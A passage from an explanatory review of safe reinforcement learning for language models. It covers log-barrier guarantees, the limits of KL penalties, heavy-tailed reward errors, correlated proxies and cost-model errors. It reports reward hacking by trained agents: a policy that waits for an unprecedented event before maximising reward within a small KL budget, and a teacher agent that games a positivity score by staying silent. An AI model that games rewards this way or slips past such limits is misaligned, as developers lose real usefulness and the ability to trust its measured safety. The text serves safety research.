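$$\frac{D}{\mu}\cdot\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N z_n v_n,$$

where $D$ is the number of trainable parameters and $N$ is the number of pairs. The factor $D/\mu$ also magnifies noise. With 8 parameters and changes of length 0.1, it is 80.

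To reduce the noise, both models in a pair use the same random seed, so they write the same text until the difference in their parameters leads them to choose different tokens. With separate seeds, even two identical models would write different replies, and the evaluators' preference between them would be pure noise. Each pair also has its own random direction. Earlier methods used one direction for all the pairs in an iteration. This gives the right gradient on average, but the estimate may be far off in any single update, so it cannot show that the update is safe.

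The step length follows the same rule as in earlier log-barrier methods, so no update can use more than half of the margin.

### The guarantee and the number of judgements

Chen and colleagues prove that over $T$ updates, with probability at least $1-T\delta$, every updated model has a margin of at least $k\eta$ and every changed copy has a margin of at least $k\eta/2$. Here $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of error per update, $\eta$ is the strength of the barrier and $k$ is a constant. The copies are safe because the algorithm keeps $\mu$, the length of each change, small enough that no change can reduce the margin by more than $k\eta/2$.

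For the updated models, the proof shows that when the smallest margin gets close to zero, the barrier outweighs the reward and the product of the small margins cannot fall. One margin can still shrink while another grows, so $k$ gets much smaller as the number of limits increases. By the paper's formula, $k$ is at most 1/12 for one limit and about 1/105,000 for three. Like earlier log-barrier proofs, this one assumes that some direction always leads away from all the nearby limits.

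To get within about $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy, the algorithm needs on the order of

$$\varepsilon^{-8}+D^5\varepsilon^{-7}$$

judgements, apart from logarithms. The exponents are high partly because the barrier divides by the margin. The gradients need an accuracy of about $\varepsilon$, but the margins need an accuracy of about $\varepsilon^2$. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the first term by 256, and doubling the number of trainable parameters multiplies the second by 32. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the leading term does not depend on $D$. But even with 8 parameters, if we ignore constants, the first term is larger only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 1/33,000.

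### ZO-LBPG's experiments

Chen and colleagues compared ZO-LBPG with ZPGPD-HF, a primal-dual method that also learns from judgements but guarantees safety only on average over training. The first test was an artificial problem with six states, three actions and three limits, where the starting policy had a reward of 3.87 and the best safe policy 5.31. They ran each method ten times with many judgements per question and ten times with few.

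The second test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with its weights frozen and eight trainable numbers added. These numbers shift the model along directions that separate safe from unsafe replies and more helpful from less helpful ones. The reward and cost models from Safe RLHF replaced human evaluators. The starting model had a helpfulness of 2.39 and a margin of 0.89. Each method had three runs of 300 updates, and a single run without a limit served as a reference.

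| Test | Method | Updated models over the limit | Lowest margin | Final reward or helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, many judgements | ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.08 | 4.73 |
| | ZPGPD-HF | 66.6% | −0.12 | 5.23 |
| Artificial, few judgements | ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.13 | 4.38 |
| | ZPGPD-HF | 68.9% | −0.18 | 5.13 |
| Language model | ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.03 | 2.74 |
| | ZPGPD-HF | 43.5% | −0.51 | 2.94 |
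| | No limit | 91.7% | −1.03 | 3.52 |

In the artificial problem, ZO-LBPG's changed copies were safe too, with a lowest margin of 0.048, but staying safe reduced its reward. With many judgements, ZO-LBPG closed about 60% of the reward gap between the starting policy and the best safe one, while ZPGPD-HF closed about 94%. In the language-model test, ZPGPD-HF's safe models alone still had a helpfulness of 2.86, so breaking the limit explains less than half of its lead.

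The language model results are less certain than they look from the zeros in the table. Each margin estimate had a standard error of about 0.05, so a model with an estimated margin of 0.025 could have been slightly over the limit. However, the lowest of 900 estimates tends to be lower than the true value. Each changed copy wrote only one reply, so the researchers could check only the average margin of the 512 copies in an iteration. They also replaced the theorem's error allowances with smaller ones based on the spread of the data.

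Each run adjusted only eight numbers and used 256 simulated judgements per question, or about 157 million in total. A person taking ten seconds over each judgement would need about 220 working years to complete a single run.

### What a KL budget permits

A developer with a safe reference model might avoid this expense by keeping the fine-tuned model close to it, since a small enough KL divergence limits harm. By the inequality used in CPO's proof, the probability of a harmful reply can rise by at most $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, where $D_{KL}$ is the divergence over a whole reply. For example, a divergence of 0.02 allows a rise of at most 10 percentage points.

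A larger divergence budget allows much larger changes in behaviour. If the reference model does something with probability $p$, making the trained model always do it requires a divergence of $\log(1/p)$ nats. Ten nats are enough to make the trained model always do something the reference model does once in 22,000 conversations.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) points out that the reference model is only an imitation of people. Suppose people never take some action, but the reference model gives it a probability of one in a thousand because it has too little data to rule it out. A trained model that copies the reference model exactly has zero KL divergence from the reference model but infinite KL divergence from the people.

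They prove that an ideal imitator would have this problem too. Their imitator gives weight to every computable explanation of people's behaviour, and more weight to those that take less code to write. One explanation might be that people will keep acting as they always have. Another is that they will act that way until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever maximises the reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. If the second explanation takes 20 more bits to write, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the weight of the first.

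A reinforcement learning agent can wait for the event and then follow the second explanation. This adds at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, of KL divergence from the starting model, however long the agent continues afterwards. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

Another experiment used a real model, Mixtral, as both the reference and the starting point. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. With a divergence budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring model gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few exchanges, because silence became likely under the reference model once the pattern was established.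 When another language model judged pairs of transcripts, it preferred the original model's teaching to this agent's in 89% of cases, and to that of an agent with a 10-nat budget in 85%.

In longer conversations with the same total budget, the empty replies were at least as frequent, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total divergence. They acknowledge that the experiment does not confirm the whole theory. Silence is simple, but the test did not show that reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general, and no real model is an ideal imitator.

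One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people it imitates would give it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks for help instead. If one of the plausible models is correct, a policy that stays within a KL budget of this imitator also stays within the same budget of the people. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so it could not be tested.

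### Rare replies with extreme scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward model's score as true usefulness plus an error, and shows that the result depends on how often the error is extremely large. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than exponentially.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high average scores and almost no KL divergence from the reference model, yet are no more useful than it. For example, suppose the error in a reference model's reply exceeds any large number $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A model can raise its average score by about 1 point or more, with a KL divergence of 0.013, if one in a thousand of its replies has an error above 1,000. If instead one in a million has an error above a million, it gains at least as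 much with a divergence of about 0.00003.

The same mathematics applies to harm. If the harm from the reference model's replies is heavy-tailed, a policy can be extremely close to the reference and still cause arbitrarily large average harm. Capping the harm score of each reply removes this problem mathematically, but a catastrophic reply then counts the same as a moderately harmful one.

If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and unrelated to usefulness, weakening the KL penalty can make the model as useful as one likes. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. Using the best text they found in 1% of replies would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. But they could search only a tiny part of all possible text, and they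 suspect that errors are related to usefulness in practice. In that case, even light tails may not prevent training from making a model worse.

### Similar actions, different outcomes

Two policies can choose nearly the same actions and end up in very different states. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give the example of a simulated insulin controller whose reward emphasises the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses nearly the same actions as the safe one, but it lets the patient's blood sugar move far outside the healthy range.

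They therefore use the $\chi^2$ divergence to compare how often two policies visit each combination of state and action. It grows with the ratio of the two frequencies, whereas the KL divergence grows only with the ratio's logarithm. If a policy visits a combination 100 times as often as the reference policy does, the ratio is 100 but its logarithm is only 4.6.

Suppose the reward that the agent sees has a correlation $q$ with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

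$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \frac1q\Big(\Delta_{\text{seen}}-\sqrt{(1-q^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

where each $\Delta$ is the improvement over the reference, in standard deviations. For example, if a policy spends 10% of its time in situations where the reference spent 1%, and otherwise behaves the same way, $\chi^2$ is 0.82. With $q=0.8$, the reward that the agent sees must improve by more than 0.54 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any true improvement.

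In the insulin simulation, the reference policy had a true reward of −72.6 thousand. Training without a penalty lowered it to −599 thousand. Training with a KL penalty on actions gave −73.4 thousand, slightly below the reference, while a $\chi^2$ penalty on visited states and actions gave −47.6 thousand. The difference was small in a chatbot test, where the KL penalty gave 16.8 and the $\chi^2$ penalty 16.9, compared with 16.4 for the reference. For a single reply, limiting the actions is equivalent to limiting the states. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ when language models hold long conversations or use tools.

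These results show each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A developer would not know the true reward or the correlation $q$. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a correlated reward.

### When the cost model is wrong

All the guarantees in this field limit the cost that the agent measures. If $\hat c$ is the measured cost and $c$ is the real harm, then

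$$J_c(\pi)=J_{\hat c}(\pi)+\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,(c-\hat c)\Big].$$

A safety proof guarantees that the modelled cost stays within the budget, but it does not cover errors in the cost model. If the cost model is wrong, CPO would predict the wrong cost, a log barrier would enforce the wrong margin, and SOOPER would switch to the baseline too late or not at all. A developer may also wrongly certify the baseline as safe.

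The cost model in Safe RLHF correctly classified about 86% of test replies as safe or unsafe. Suppose 10% of a language model's replies are harmful and the cost model misses 15% of those. If training removes all the harmful replies that the cost model detects, 1.5% of replies are still harmful, but the harm rate measured by the cost model is zero. If the missed replies also score well on helpfulness, training makes them more common without changing the measured rate.

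New labels can reveal such errors. Dai and colleagues collected them in every round, and the accuracy of their safety classification fell from 96% in the first to 85% in the second, when they added the provocative prompts. ZO-LBPG avoids a learned cost model but depends on its evaluators. If they all overlook the same flaw, asking more of them only increases confidence in a wrong margin. Chen and colleagues' experiment could not reveal this problem because it used the same cost model to simulate the judgements and measure the results.

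Laidlaw and colleagues make a related objection, that cost limits in general move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints.

### Withheld text and irreversible actions

A brief violation of the cost limit during training may do little damage, unless someone deploys one of the intermediate models, because a developer can discard a harmful reply before any user reads it. Dai and colleagues recommend adding checks before and after the model writes. During training, the people most exposed to harmful text are the crowdworkers who label it, and Dai and colleagues arranged regular meetings to help theirs cope with the stress.

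An agent that sends emails, deletes files or transfers money can do damage before anyone scores its action. ZO-LBPG estimated each margin from 1,024 finished replies, and even a policy with a positive margin may produce some harmful replies. If those replies were bank transfers, stopping the training would not recover the money. Some actions also lead into traps that no later policy can leave.

Paired samples are also harder to obtain for agents. A researcher can give two models the same prompt and random seed, but a customer who is sent two versions of an email will read the second having already seen the first. Running the agent in a copy of its environment would solve this, but only if the copy responds as the real environment does.

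A developer could also hold each action until a person or another program approves it, so that the action does no harm while it waits. But the checker has to recognise the danger from the command alone, and a command to delete a folder looks the same whether or not a backup exists.
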